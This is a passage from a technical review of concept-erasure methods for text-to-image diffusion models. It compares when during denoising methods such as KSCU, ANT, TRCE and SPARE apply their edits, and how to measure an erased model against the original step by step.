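KSCU changes the order of training as well as the range of steps. ESD picks timesteps at random, while KSCU works through a list called the key step table, which runs from step $S$ to the final step $E$ and then begins again. After eight passes, the starting point moves forward by one step. When the concept is nudity, $S$ is step 15 of 50.

The researchers train the steps from early to late because the model being edited generates its own training states. If they trained step 40 before step 20, the change at step 20 would alter the path after it, and the model might no longer reach the state on which step 40 was trained. This order avoids that problem within each pass. It also saves time, because one more denoising step turns the current training state into the next one.

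KSCU is close to repeated training on a fixed range of steps, in order, because the range hardly changes. If each of the 700 training updates for nudity uses one entry of the table, the first eight passes cover steps 15 to 50 and take 288 updates. The next eight start at step 16 and take 280. Training ends during the fourth pass that starts at step 17.

KSCU's loss for the concept prompt is the ESD loss with $\eta=1$. It adds a second loss for the unconditional prediction, because a state that already shows the concept can lead to more of it without any prompt. The target for that prediction is

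$$(1+\lambda_1)\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\lambda_1\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t),\qquad \lambda_1=(1000-t)\times 2\times10^{-5}$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original model's weights. The push away from the concept grows as the image becomes cleaner. KSCU also varies the wording of the concept prompt and adds noise to its text vectors during training, so that the erasure does not depend on one phrase.

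When Zhang and colleagues varied the range of steps within KSCU, they got a rather different picture from the one with ESD:

| Steps on which KSCU trained | Erasure accuracy | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.0% | 54.5% | 18.8 |
| Last 80% | 96.1% | 48.1% | 14.3 |
| Last 70% | 96.5% | 47.2% | 14.1 |
| Last 60% | 79.7% | 85.3% | 15.7 |
| First 80% | 92.1% | 58.1% | 14.1 |
| First 70% | 91.1% | 59.8% | 15.6 |

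With KSCU, training on the first 70% of the steps doesn't ruin the model. The FID is 15.6, compared with 69.7 for ESD, so the collapse depends on the training method as well as on which steps are trained. Training on the first 70% erased more than training on the last 70% with ESD, but less with KSCU.

The most informative result is the drop from 96.5% to 79.7% when training starts at 40% of the run instead of 30%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fine details of nudity emerge between those two points. A critical window would also produce this drop, because more trajectories would already be committed to nudity when the edit began. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but both imply that the steps just after 30% matter.

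This is compatible with the researchers' finding that an image can turn out nude even if only the first five steps used the prompt. The remaining steps in that test were neutral, whereas KSCU trains the model to move away from nudity during those steps. For a while, the model can still redirect a state that would otherwise lead to nudity.

The end of the range seems to matter too. In a variant that left the final steps untrained, erasure accuracy fell to 88.5% and attack success rose to 89.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model drawing the concept again in those steps. That can't be the full explanation, since the run trained on the first 70% of steps also left the last steps untrained and did better on both measures.

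Small differences in these tables deserve caution. The unconditional loss has a weight of only $10^{-4}$ in the total, yet removing it lowered erasure accuracy from 96.5% to 92.2%. Such a weak term seems unlikely to have that much effect, so some of the 4.3-point drop may be variation between training runs. The gaps between the three ESD runs are about as large.

The order of the steps may matter more than the choice of range. When Zhang and colleagues added the key step table to ESD trained on the last 70% of steps, erasure accuracy rose from 85.9% to 90.5% and attack success fell from 80.9% to 62.7%. Restricting ESD from all steps to the last 70% changed its accuracy by only 2.3 points. The table also improved FID for two other methods, from 19.8 to 17.5 for EDiff and from 18.1 to 15.2 for SHS, but their erasure accuracy fell by about one point.

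### Reversing guidance partway through

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, began with an experiment that changes no weights at all. They let guidance pull the image towards the prompt until timestep $t'$ and then reversed it:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+s\cdot\text{sgn}(t-t')\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

The sign is $+1$ before the switch and $-1$ afterwards. Because the network stays the same, the intervention is confined to the chosen steps. The researchers tried three switch points in a 50-step run. Reversing guidance after five steps destroyed the structure of the image. Reversing it after 15 steps changed the attribute in the prompt and left a natural picture: a doctor became a model, a man became a woman, and old and young people became middle-aged. Reversing it after 25 steps changed only fine details.

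These are selected examples without success rates, but they suggest a useful range of steps for removing such attributes, late enough to avoid damaging the image but before the attribute is fixed. The successful switch came at 30% of the run, which is also where KSCU starts training to erase nudity.

Their erasure method, ANT, tries to build this behaviour into the weights. With $\delta=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)$ as the original model's direction towards the concept, the two main terms of its loss are

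$$\underbrace{\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)+\eta\delta]\big\|^2}_{t>t'}\quad\text{and}\quad\underbrace{\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\delta]\big\|^2}_{t\le t'}$$

The first term preserves the pull towards the concept in the early steps, and the second applies the ESD target only in the later steps. Two further terms keep the unconditional prediction close to the original in both stages. Every update draws one timestep from each stage, so it trains preservation and erasure together.

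Li and colleagues tested the parts of this loss by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while trying to preserve 100 others. They then checked how often a face recognition system could still identify the celebrities in each group. With the original model, the system recognised 96.5% of portraits of the celebrities to be erased and 93.9% of those to be preserved.

| Training | Erased celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
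|---|---|---|
| Erase at all steps | 1.9% | 77.9% |
| Erase only after $t'$ | 3.1% | 80.9% |
| Also preserve the early steps | 9.1% | 85.5% |
| Also preserve the unconditional prediction (full ANT) | 4.3% | 88.1% |

Restricting the steps improved preservation by only three points. Most of the gain came from the terms that explicitly preserve the original predictions. According to Li and colleagues, the restricted edit still disturbed the early steps, probably because all steps share the same weights. The early-preservation term addresses this, but at first it also made the erased celebrities easier to recognise.

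For nudity, the choice of which weights to train seems to have mattered much more than timing. ANT finds the weights with the largest gradients for each of many prompts and starting noises, and trains only those that appear every time. On the 4,703 prompts of the full I2P set, this left 23 detected body parts, down from 743 in the original model. Applying the same loss to the entire U-Net left 295, more than the 123 left by ESD-u. A late starting point was therefore not enough to beat ESD-u, which trains on every step.

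The effect on quality is less certain. Li and colleagues report that ANT's FID after erasing nudity was 14.44, close to the original model's 14.04. Zhang and colleagues measured 25.4 in their own test and described the model as damaged. They also found that ANT erased only 14.5% of styles on UnlearnCanvas, a set of test images that combine known objects and styles. The method may be sensitive to its settings, and we can't learn much about the effect of timing alone from either set of results.

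Results from KSCU also suggest that weight edits spread to other steps. To erase specific people and objects, Zhang and colleagues trained only on the last 20% of steps, according to the settings in their appendix. After this training, a prompt for the Eiffel Tower produced a highway, and one for the *Titanic* produced a small boat. The picture is nearly finished by those last steps, and Tinaz and colleagues found that editing activations late in generation changed little more than texture. An edit that acted only in the last ten steps could hardly turn a tower into a road, so training on the late steps must have changed the early ones too.

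### Choosing steps for each concept

Miao, Fang and colleagues found that generating each concept depends on a small set of timesteps. Their method, *SDErasure*, identifies these timesteps automatically with a diffusion classifier.

A diffusion classifier uses the image generator itself to decide which of several descriptions fits an image. It adds known noise $\epsilon$ to the image and has the network predict that noise once with each description. A network trained on captioned images makes a smaller error when the caption is right, so the classifier repeats this for many timesteps and noises and chooses the description with the smallest average error. If all descriptions are equally likely beforehand, the probabilities are approximately

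$$P(c\mid x_0)\approx\frac{\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\!\big(-\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c',t)\|^2\big)}$$

To study timing, one can keep the errors for different timesteps separate instead of averaging them. The quantity of interest is how much the concept's name reduces the error at each timestep:

$$g(t)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2\Big]$$

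The earlier example of churches at $m$ and barns at $-m$ shows why this can locate a critical window. For an image of a church and an exact network, the prediction with the prompt "church" has no error. The prediction without a prompt has a squared error of $4r|m|^2(1-p)^2$, where $r$ is the signal-to-noise ratio and $p$ is the probability of a church given the noisy state. In the earliest steps $r$ is nearly zero, so the prompt can't improve the prediction much. In the last steps $p$ is nearly one, so the prediction is accurate even without the prompt.

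In between, the prompt helps. The average gap is about 0.05 where the state predicts the outcome correctly in 59% of runs, 0.32 where it does so in 76%, and 0.19 where it does so in 99%. The gap peaks at about 0.48 between the 76% and 99% points. At least in this idealised case, a large gap therefore marks the steps where the choice between church and barn is being made.

Miao and colleagues then train the model to give the predictions of a substitute concept, and add two losses, one to preserve the early steps and one to preserve other concepts. They report that their method lowers FID from 9.51 to 6.74 while still erasing the target. This supports the combination as a whole, but doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right steps, since the two preservation losses also protect quality.

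Mola and colleagues isolate that choice better in their method, SPARE. SPARE adds noise to images of the unwanted concept and trains the edited model, when prompted with that concept, to match the original model's predictions for a replacement. A second loss term preserves the predictions for other images. The training can use any range of timesteps, so the researchers could compare ranges with the same loss.

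The researchers replaced seven styles with other styles and stopped after only 50 updates. The table shows the share of images that a classifier still assigned to the old style, for three of the seven styles and on average across all seven. The custom range is the window of steps that the researchers found for each pair of styles by prompt switching.

| Old style and replacement | Late ($t$ = 0–600) | Early ($t$ = 400–1,000) | All steps | Custom range |
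|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon, Cold Warm | 100% | 66% | 88% | 72% |
| Picasso, Cartoon | 0% | 52% | 22% | 4% |
| Artist Sketch, Bricks | 82% | 50% | 38% | 42% |
| Average of all seven | 45% | 55% | 37% | 31% |

Late training erased Picasso completely and left Cartoon untouched, so "style" is too broad a category for choosing a range. For two of the seven styles, training on all steps worked better than training on either the late or the early range. The custom range did best on average, but it beat all-step training for only four of the seven styles. If each result is based on 50 images, as the rounding suggests, the averages correspond to 109 and 131 remaining images out of 350, which is an encouraging difference but not a large one.

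Because training stops so early, this tests how quickly an edit takes effect, and a short-lived advantage may not matter to someone who can train for longer. Mola and colleagues found an advantage that shrank with further training when they erased celebrities. After 100 updates, the custom range gave lower CLIP similarity to the erased person than all-step training did in all four pairs, by 0.006 on average. At a later checkpoint, the average difference was 0.002.

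Late training also helped preserve the rest of the image when the researchers replaced Colin Powell with Barack Obama. Training on timesteps 100 to 650 mostly kept the original pose and colours, while training on all timesteps changed them along with the face. This comparison is based on example images, but it fits the idea that a similar-looking replacement needs changes only at the later steps.

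A method could also act at every step but with different strength. Bandara and colleagues set the strength of an erasure in proportion to the concept's energy, their measure of how much the prompt adds at each step. A simple model shows what such a rule assumes. Let $\lambda_t$ be the strength at step $t$, $E_t$ the concept's energy and $h_t$ the harm that an edit does there. If the benefit is $\sum_t\lambda_tE_t$ and the total harm $\sum_t h_t\lambda_t^2$ must stay below a fixed limit, the best schedule is

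$$\lambda_t\propto\frac{E_t}{h_t}$$

Making strength proportional to energy is thus best if an edit does equal harm at every step. Nudity has nearly twice as much energy in the first five of 30 steps as in the next five, so a proportional rule acts most strongly at the beginning. But if edits in the first five steps did four times as much harm as later ones, the best strength there would be only about half of that in the next five, so knowing when a concept is active is not enough to decide when to erase it.

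Researchers can also avoid choosing steps in advance by training on complete trajectories, as Vysotskyi and colleagues do in their reinforcement learning method.

### Early edits that preserve quality

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) designed *TRCE* to act in the first half of generation. Citing Raya and Ambrogioni, they reason that the image's outline forms before a turning point and the specific details after it, so a small change before that point should be enough to redirect the trajectory.

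TRCE works in two stages. The first is a closed-form edit to the cross-attention layers, similar to UCE's. It changes how they process the end-of-prompt marker, whose vector carries information about the whole prompt. This helps with prompts that imply sexual content without using an obvious word.

The second stage starts from states that the original model produced during the first 50% of steps for sexual prompts. The original model makes two strongly guided predictions for each state, $f_{\text{unsafe}}$ for the sexual concept and $f_{\text{safe}}$ for an opposite such as "a person wearing clothes". Training then reduces

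$$\max\!\big(\|\hat\epsilon-f_{\text{safe}}\|^2-\|\hat\epsilon-f_{\text{unsafe}}\|^2+\text{margin},\,0\big)$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the edited model's prediction. Once the prediction is closer to the safe target than to the unsafe one by the required margin, the loss is zero and the push stops. Another term preserves the unconditional predictions on ordinary trajectories at all steps. Only the self-attention layers and the query matrices of the cross-attention layers change, so this stage doesn't alter how the model reads the prompt's words.

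Chen and colleagues tested the stages separately and together on 931 I2P prompts. They computed FID against the original model's images, so their FID measures how far an edit changes the model's ordinary output and can't be compared with the KSCU values.

| Edit | Images with detected nudity | FID from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | – |
| Text stage only | 5.1% | 11.94 |
| Early steering only | 13.9% | 11.03 |
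| Both | 1.3% | 12.08 |

Early steering alone removed well over half of the nudity and changed ordinary images less than the text stage did. This is good evidence against the claim that training on early steps necessarily destroys structure. The preservation term is part of the reason. When Chen and colleagues removed it from the combined method, FID rose from 12.08 to 14.64, and the nudity rate fell further, to 0.2%.

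The weakness of acting early is evident in the remaining 13.9%. Chen and colleagues explain that the prompt still names or implies the concept in the later steps and can bring it back. This resembles an insertion experiment, and Görgün and colleagues found that many concepts can still be inserted around the middle of generation. The early change of direction is more likely to last once the text stage has weakened the prompt.

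### Explaining the disagreement between early and late methods

The methods that recommend late intervention and the one that recommends early intervention overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Counting from pure noise, with ANT's switch points read on its 50-step scale, they train their erasure loss on these parts of a run:

| Method | Concept | Range of the run |
|---|---|---|
| KSCU | Nudity and object classes | 30% to 100% |
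| KSCU | Styles | 50% to 100% |
| KSCU | Specific people and objects | 80% to 100% |
| ANT | Nudity | 14% to 100% |
| ANT | Celebrities | 20% to 100% |
| ANT | Styles | 6% to 100% |
| TRCE | Sexual content | 0% to 50% |

For nudity, all three methods train between 30% and 50%, a range that includes the steps where KSCU's erasure accuracy depended strongly on the starting point. ANT's "mid-to-late" range for nudity begins after only seven of 50 steps.

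**Different concepts.** Concepts differ in timing, as the experiments with SPARE show, but this can't account for the main disagreement, because KSCU, ANT and TRCE all erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and their recommended ranges still differ. For styles, the recommendations are almost opposite, since KSCU starts halfway through and ANT after three steps. In prompt-switching experiments, many styles are settled early, which favours ANT's range, yet KSCU completely erased all ten styles in its main test. Either those styles can still be changed late, or KSCU's training also changes the early steps.

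Researchers who want to preserve the original composition have a good reason to intervene late. Li and colleagues want a prompt for an erased concept to give a natural image with the same general structure, and Mola and colleagues value an unchanged pose. For someone who only wants to remove nudity, a completely different picture may be fine. FID on ordinary captions doesn't measure whether structure or pose is preserved, because those captions have nothing to do with the erased concept. ANT's main celebrity test measures a different side effect, the loss of other people's faces.

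This explains some of the difference in what researchers recommend. It doesn't explain why KSCU had an FID of 15.6 and ESD had one of 69.7 after training on the same first 70% of steps, since FID measures the same kind of damage in both.

The kind of edit explains more of why some early edits damage the image and others don't. In the example of churches and barns, ESD and guidance together pushed the prediction far beyond any real barn. TRCE stops pushing when the prediction is far enough on the safe side, and SPARE aims at an ordinary prediction for another concept.

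The training states differ as well. ESD and KSCU train on states from the model they are editing, which show the concept less and less often as the erasure progresses. TRCE uses states from the original model, and SPARE adds noise to images of the concept, so both keep training on states that contain it. "Late" edits by KSCU and SPARE may therefore teach the model quite different things.

Most importantly, weight edits trained at some steps also affect the others, whereas the effects of reversing guidance during sampling or changing activations at a single step do not spread in this way. Timing results from these last two methods are therefore more trustworthy, and they agree reasonably well that large changes need to happen early while smaller ones can happen later. If training on late steps erases a concept, that training was sufficient, but the erasure may take effect at other steps.

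### What a matched experiment would hold fixed

A fair comparison would use ranges of steps that don't overlap, with the same concept, loss, trainable weights, training states and number of updates for each range. It would also need to compare models with the same level of erasure or the same damage to other concepts, since identical training can change the weights by different amounts at different noise levels. Several training runs per range would show whether a difference of four points is larger than the variation between runs.

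The experiment would also have to separate the steps used in training from the steps at which the edit acts. SPARE stores its edit in a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights that users can switch on or off while the model is running. A researcher could train one adapter on early steps and another on late steps, then test each with the adapter on only during the early or only during the late part of generation. If the adapter trained on late steps removed churches when active only in the early steps, the removal would be due to the edit spreading to steps outside its training range. If it worked only when active late, the removal would be due to the late steps themselves.

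Finally, the researchers would need to count damaged images separately from clean images without the concept. Otherwise, a range of steps that ruins the model can look like the best one for erasure, as may have happened with the first 70% of steps in ESD.

Models that need only a few steps complicate the comparison, because each step covers a much wider range of noise. In a four-step model, the first step is 25% of the run, and "the last 70%" doesn't correspond to a whole number of steps. Noise levels are a better basis for comparing such a model with a 50-step one. A one-step model goes from pure noise to the finished image in a single pass, so there are no later steps in which an edit could redirect a half-finished image or the prompt could restore a concept. An "early" or "late" edit to such a model can only mean one made at an earlier or later layer of the network.

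## Comparing the original and the erased model step by step

Switching an adapter on for only part of a run can reveal when an edit takes effect, but most erased models don't allow this. A researcher who has the weights of both the original and erased models can instead compare their noise predictions at each step. *TILDE* (2026), a paper on erasure, points out that any change to a sampling step can be written as a change to the noise prediction. The comparison therefore works even for SLD, which steers the sampler without changing the weights, if the researcher counts the steering as part of the prediction.

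### Shared states and free runs

In a shared-state comparison, both models receive the same noisy latent $z_t$, prompt $c$ and timestep $t$. If $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones, the difference at that step, averaged over many latents, is

$$D(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

In a free-running comparison, the two models share only the prompt and the starting noise. Each follows its own trajectory, and the researcher measures how far apart their latents are at each step. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) defines this deviation for flow-matching models as $e_t=z'_t-z_t$, where $z'_t$ is the erased model's latent and $z_t$ is the original model's.

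With deterministic sampling, each update has the form $z_{t-1}=a_tz_t+b_t\tilde\epsilon$, where $\tilde\epsilon$ is the guided prediction and $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the noise schedule. Subtracting the original model's update from the erased model's gives

$$e_{t-1}=a_te_t+b_t\big[\tilde\epsilon_\theta(z'_t)-\tilde\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z'_t)\big]+b_t\big[\tilde\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z'_t)-\tilde\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t)\big]$$

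The first bracket is a shared-state difference, measured at the erased model's current latent. The other two terms remain even if the edit has no effect at this step. They contain the deviation carried over from earlier steps and the original network's response to a different input.

Those two terms can account for nearly all of the deviation. In the example with churches at $m$ and barns at $-m$, where $|m|^2=50$, suppose a deterministic run starts 0.1 units on the church side of the midpoint. An edit moves the latent to 0.1 units on the barn side in the first step and changes nothing afterwards. With an exact network, the original run ends at a church and the edited run at a barn, so the deviation grows from 0.2 to about 14.1 units during steps in which the two networks are identical. A shared-state comparison would correctly give zero for those steps.

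Shared states have the opposite weakness, since they may include inputs that the erased model never reaches. An edit may greatly change how the network handles a partly denoised image of a church, but this has no effect on ordinary images if every trajectory turns away from churches in the first few steps. Shared states are therefore suited to finding where in the process the network has changed, while free runs show how generation as a whole has changed.

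### Choosing the states and the scale

The result of a shared-state comparison depends on which latents the researcher chooses. *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same formula to measure how similarly one model treats two prompts. It builds the latents from random noise instead of images, and reports that this usually selects the same prompts as latents recovered from images would.

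That shortcut may be fine for ranking prompts, but it would work badly for finding when an erasure acts. Mixing Gaussian noise with more Gaussian noise, in the proportions $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, gives Gaussian noise again, because the variances $\bar\alpha_t$ and $1-\bar\alpha_t$ add up to one. The latent is therefore pure noise at every timestep and never contains a partly formed image of, say, a church. It would be better to use latents saved from the original model's runs with the concept prompt, or images of the concept with noise added.

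The same difference in predicted noise changes the predicted clean image more at early denoising steps than at late ones. The difference is multiplied by about 10 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$ but by only one third at $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$, so its effect on the image is about 30 times larger at the earlier step.

A method by Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, shows how this can mislead. They pair each image of the concept with an edited copy that lacks it, such as a Van Gogh painting and a realistic version of the same scene. They then add noise to the first image and train the model to predict the second as the clean result. The target for the noise prediction is

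$$\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(z^{\text{source}}-z^{\text{copy}}\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise they added. The second term has a factor of 0.1 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$ and 3 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.9$. On a plot of noise differences this would look like a late edit, even though the model aims for the same realistic picture at every step. Plotting the predicted clean images as well would avoid the mistake.

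Each step also needs its own baseline. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tracked ten harmless prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured how much the attention maps, latents and noise predictions changed from one step to the next. These changes followed a similar course for all ten prompts. The difference between the original and erased models may also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the concept, so researchers should compare it with the difference for unrelated prompts at the same step.

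### Promptless and prompt-dependent change

Guidance combines two predictions, and an edit can change either. Let $u$ be the prediction without the prompt and $g$ the amount by which the prompt changes it. The guided prediction is $\tilde\epsilon=u+s\,g$, so the difference between the two models splits into

$$\Delta\tilde\epsilon=\Delta u+s\,\Delta g$$

Here is an invented example for one shared state with $s=7.5$. The numbers are components along the concept's direction, so higher values mean a stronger push towards the concept.

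| Model | Without prompt ($u$) | With prompt ($u+g$) | Effect of the prompt ($g$) | Guided prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Edited model A | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Edited model B | −2.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Edited model C | 4.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 | 2.5 |

With guidance, models A and B take the same step away from the concept. Model A does so only because the prompt's effect has reversed, and without a prompt it behaves like the original. Model B responds to the prompt as before but moves away from the concept even when it isn't named. Comparing only the predictions with the prompt would give a change of 0.4 for A and 3.0 for B, although the sampler takes the same step for both. In model C, the change in the prediction without a prompt and the change in the prompt's effect cancel, so neither is visible in the guided prediction.

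Model A fits Lu and colleagues' avoidance account, and model B looks more like removal. Both patterns are only suggestive, because the same numbers can arise in other ways.

An unchanged promptless prediction, for example, may only mean that the researcher tested states in which the concept hardly matters. Suppose a perfect edit deletes a concept from everything the model can generate and keeps the rest in proportion. Since the ideal promptless prediction is a weighted average over all concepts, deleting one that has probability $p$ in the current state changes it by

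$$\Delta u=-\frac{p}{1-p}\,g^*$$

where $g^*$ is the effect of the prompt in the original model. In pure noise, a concept that appears in one image in a thousand has $p=0.001$. The promptless prediction then changes by only a thousandth of $g^*$, even though the model has lost the concept completely. At $p=0.5$ the change is as large as $g^*$, and at $p=0.99$ it is 99 times as large. To find removal in the promptless part, one has to look at states that already resemble the concept.

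A changed promptless prediction is also ambiguous. Stable Diffusion computes it by passing an empty prompt through the same cross-attention layers, so editing their key and value matrices can change it without changing the weights that produce shapes. The network may also have learned to steer away from the concept without a prompt, as KSCU trains it to do, or the edit may have damaged the network generally. Testing the promptless prediction on half-finished images of other things would help detect general damage.

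The split is an approximation. In theory, a conditional diffusion model is equivalent to an unconditional one combined with a classifier, but *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports that the two did not match when trained on several datasets. The prompt-dependent part is therefore not a pure measure of how strongly the model associates a state with the concept.

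Even so, there are practical reasons to examine the predictions both with and without the prompt. Xiang and colleagues observe that training only the prediction with the prompt does not explicitly constrain the other. Their method, *VisualErase*, trains both towards the same target from the same noisy latent. After ESD, ordinary prompts produced Van Gogh's style in only 2% of images, but a test that used no text recovered it in 60% of cases. After *VisualErase*, both figures were zero. One would expect these results if ESD had left the promptless prediction largely intact. But *VisualErase* also uses different training images and updates different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the promptless loss.

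For ESD, the split makes a definite prediction. If a model meets the ESD target exactly with $\eta=1$ and keeps its promptless prediction, then $\Delta g=-2g^*$. The difference between the models is largest wherever the prompt had most effect in the original, so a curve of $\Delta g$ over the steps would only repeat the original model's own profile. A ratio avoids this:

$$\rho(t)=\frac{\langle g_\theta,\,g^*\rangle}{\|g^*\|^2}$$

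It is 1 if the prompt works as before, 0 if it has no effect in the original direction, and −1 if the effect has fully reversed. An exact ESD edit would give −1 at every step. If a real edit gave −1 early and 0.5 late, it would be incomplete in the late steps. Gandikota and colleagues turned $g^*$ into pictures by amplifying it tenfold and passing it through the decoder. One could do the same with $\Delta g$ to see what an edit has changed.

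### Predicted-noise distances in AEGIS

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, used distances between noise predictions to investigate why erased concepts return. They chose five related words, "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure", and compared the predictions of original and erased models. Some of their comparisons involve adversarial prompts, which an optimiser has adjusted to bring the concept back. Each distance is the squared difference between two predictions:

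| Distance | One prediction | The other prediction |
|---|---|---|
| $d_0$ | Original model, one of the words | Original model, another of the words |
| $d_1$ | Erased model, one of the words | Original model, the same or another word |
| $d_2$ | Erased model, one of the words | Erased model, an adversarial prompt for the same or another word |

In the original model, "nudity" and "naked" were close together and the other three words were further away. After ESD erased "nudity", $d_1$ grew for "nudity" and "naked" but changed little for the others. Li and colleagues conclude that erasing a single word leaves much of the concept in place. They also found that $d_2$ was small for all five words.

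They then changed the text vector from which ESD computes the direction to reverse. Instead of using "nudity" itself, they searched for a vector whose prediction in the original model was close to both models' predictions for "nudity". They call it an adversarial erasure target. With this change, $d_2$ grew for all five words, and the model became much harder to break. They ran the same robustness test on AdvUnlearn, a method that trains the model against adversarial prompts:

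| Model | Nudity under ordinary prompts | Nudity under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 20.4% | 76.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 15.5% | 64.8% |
| ESD with the new target | 6.4% | 26.1% |
| AdvUnlearn with the new target | 1.4% | 5.6% |

Adversarial training alone made a modest difference, while the new target lowered both rates sharply for both methods. The robustness figures are convincing evidence for the new target. The evidence that $d_2$ measures robustness is weaker and comes mainly from the contrast between ESD and ESD with the new target.

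It also isn't clear why a small $d_2$ should mean that a model is vulnerable. A small $d_2$ means that the erased model makes similar predictions for the adversarial prompt and the ordinary one. Since the ordinary prompt now seldom produces nudity, this might equally be a sign that the adversarial prompt will fail. A more direct measure would be the distance between the erased model's prediction for the adversarial prompt and the original model's prediction for "nudity". If these were close at every step, the concept would probably return.

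Li and colleagues measure all three distances only at $z_T$, the pure noise with which generation begins. The distances therefore cannot show when an edit takes effect, and they can miss a prompt that makes little difference at first but a large one later.

### Large differences without erasure

Li and colleagues also prove that successful training must move the prediction for the erased concept. Let $\Delta_T$ be the squared distance in the original model between the predictions for the concept and for its replacement, and let $\delta$ be the largest remaining training error. If $\delta<\Delta_T$, then

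$$d_1\ge\big(\sqrt{\Delta_T}-\sqrt{\delta}\big)^2$$

With $\Delta_T=9$ and $\delta=1$, the prediction must have moved by at least 4, because the new prediction is close to the replacement, which is far from the old prediction. As stated, the result uses the average error over all timesteps, but the error at $z_T$ could be much larger.

More importantly, a large distance shows that the model has changed, but not that the concept has been erased, since random damage to the weights would also produce a large distance. The distance also doesn't show the direction of the change. In the invented example, where the original guided prediction was 2.5, a model with a prediction of 5.5 would be as far from the original as models A and B, but it would push harder towards the concept.

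The same caution applies to measurements of the weights. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* measures how much successive edits disturb the value matrices in the cross-attention layers. Several methods disturbed these matrices less than the paper's own method did but generated worse images, and the paper warns against ranking erasure methods by this measure alone.

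The images that the erased model draws in place of the concept can add some information. Lu and colleagues made a free-running comparison of finished images. For each concept and edit strength, they generated 25 images and measured how far their average CLIP embedding had moved from the original model's. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance kept growing as the edit became stronger, and the images often settled on one consistent replacement. With ESD, the distance soon levelled off and the replacements varied more.

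Lu and colleagues take the first pattern as a sign of removal and the second as a sign of avoidance, but they note that avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. UCE, for instance, could easily do this because it maps an erased concept to a chosen substitute through cross-attention.

### Telling the model to forget

Comparing two runs of the same model at every step can also explain why an attempted erasure fails. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user could suppress a concept by telling the model to forget it. They put a sentence such as "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" before a request for a picture of him. The models still produced pictures of him or in his style.

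The researchers looked for the cause at several stages. In the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the instruction lowered the prompt's similarity to the concept by an average of only 0.045 across ten concepts. Deleting the concept's name lowered it by 0.241, and deleting the instruction raised it slightly. In the finished images, the average CLIP similarity to the concept fell by 0.0006, based on eight images per concept and type of prompt.

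To see what happened in between, they added up the cross-attention weights on the concept's words at each denoising step $s$:

$$m(s)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{i\in I_c}A_s(q,i)$$

Here $A_s(q,i)$ is the attention from image location $q$ to word $i$, $Q$ is the set of locations, and $I_c$ contains the concept's words, so $m(s)$ is the concept's share of the attention. Averaged over all steps, the instruction reduced this share by only about 0.4 percentage points. The instruction's words did receive attention, but attention to the concept persisted throughout denoising.

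The measurements suggest that the instruction never had much effect at any step. The finished images alone could not have distinguished this from other failures, such as attention to the concept collapsing early and recovering later, where a stronger instruction in the late steps might have helped. Like other readouts, the measurements are only correlational. Lowering attention to the concept directly and checking whether the concept disappears from the image would test the explanation. The instruction also names the concept a second time, which may cancel part of its intended effect.

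### Drift on unrelated prompts

A step-by-step comparison should also show where an edit disturbs images unrelated to the concept. Erasure studies usually measure this drift on finished images. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, define preservation as the difference between the images that the original and erased models generate from the same prompt and starting noise. In practice, they compare the two models' detection rates and CLIP scores, which doesn't show how each pair of images differs.

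Xiang and colleagues likewise give every model the same 30,000 prompts and starting noises, then report FID and CLIP scores. After MACE, another erasure method, removed Van Gogh's style, FID improved from the original model's 14.0 to 12.4, while the CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 23.5. The model had clearly drifted, but these averages don't show which images changed or at which steps.

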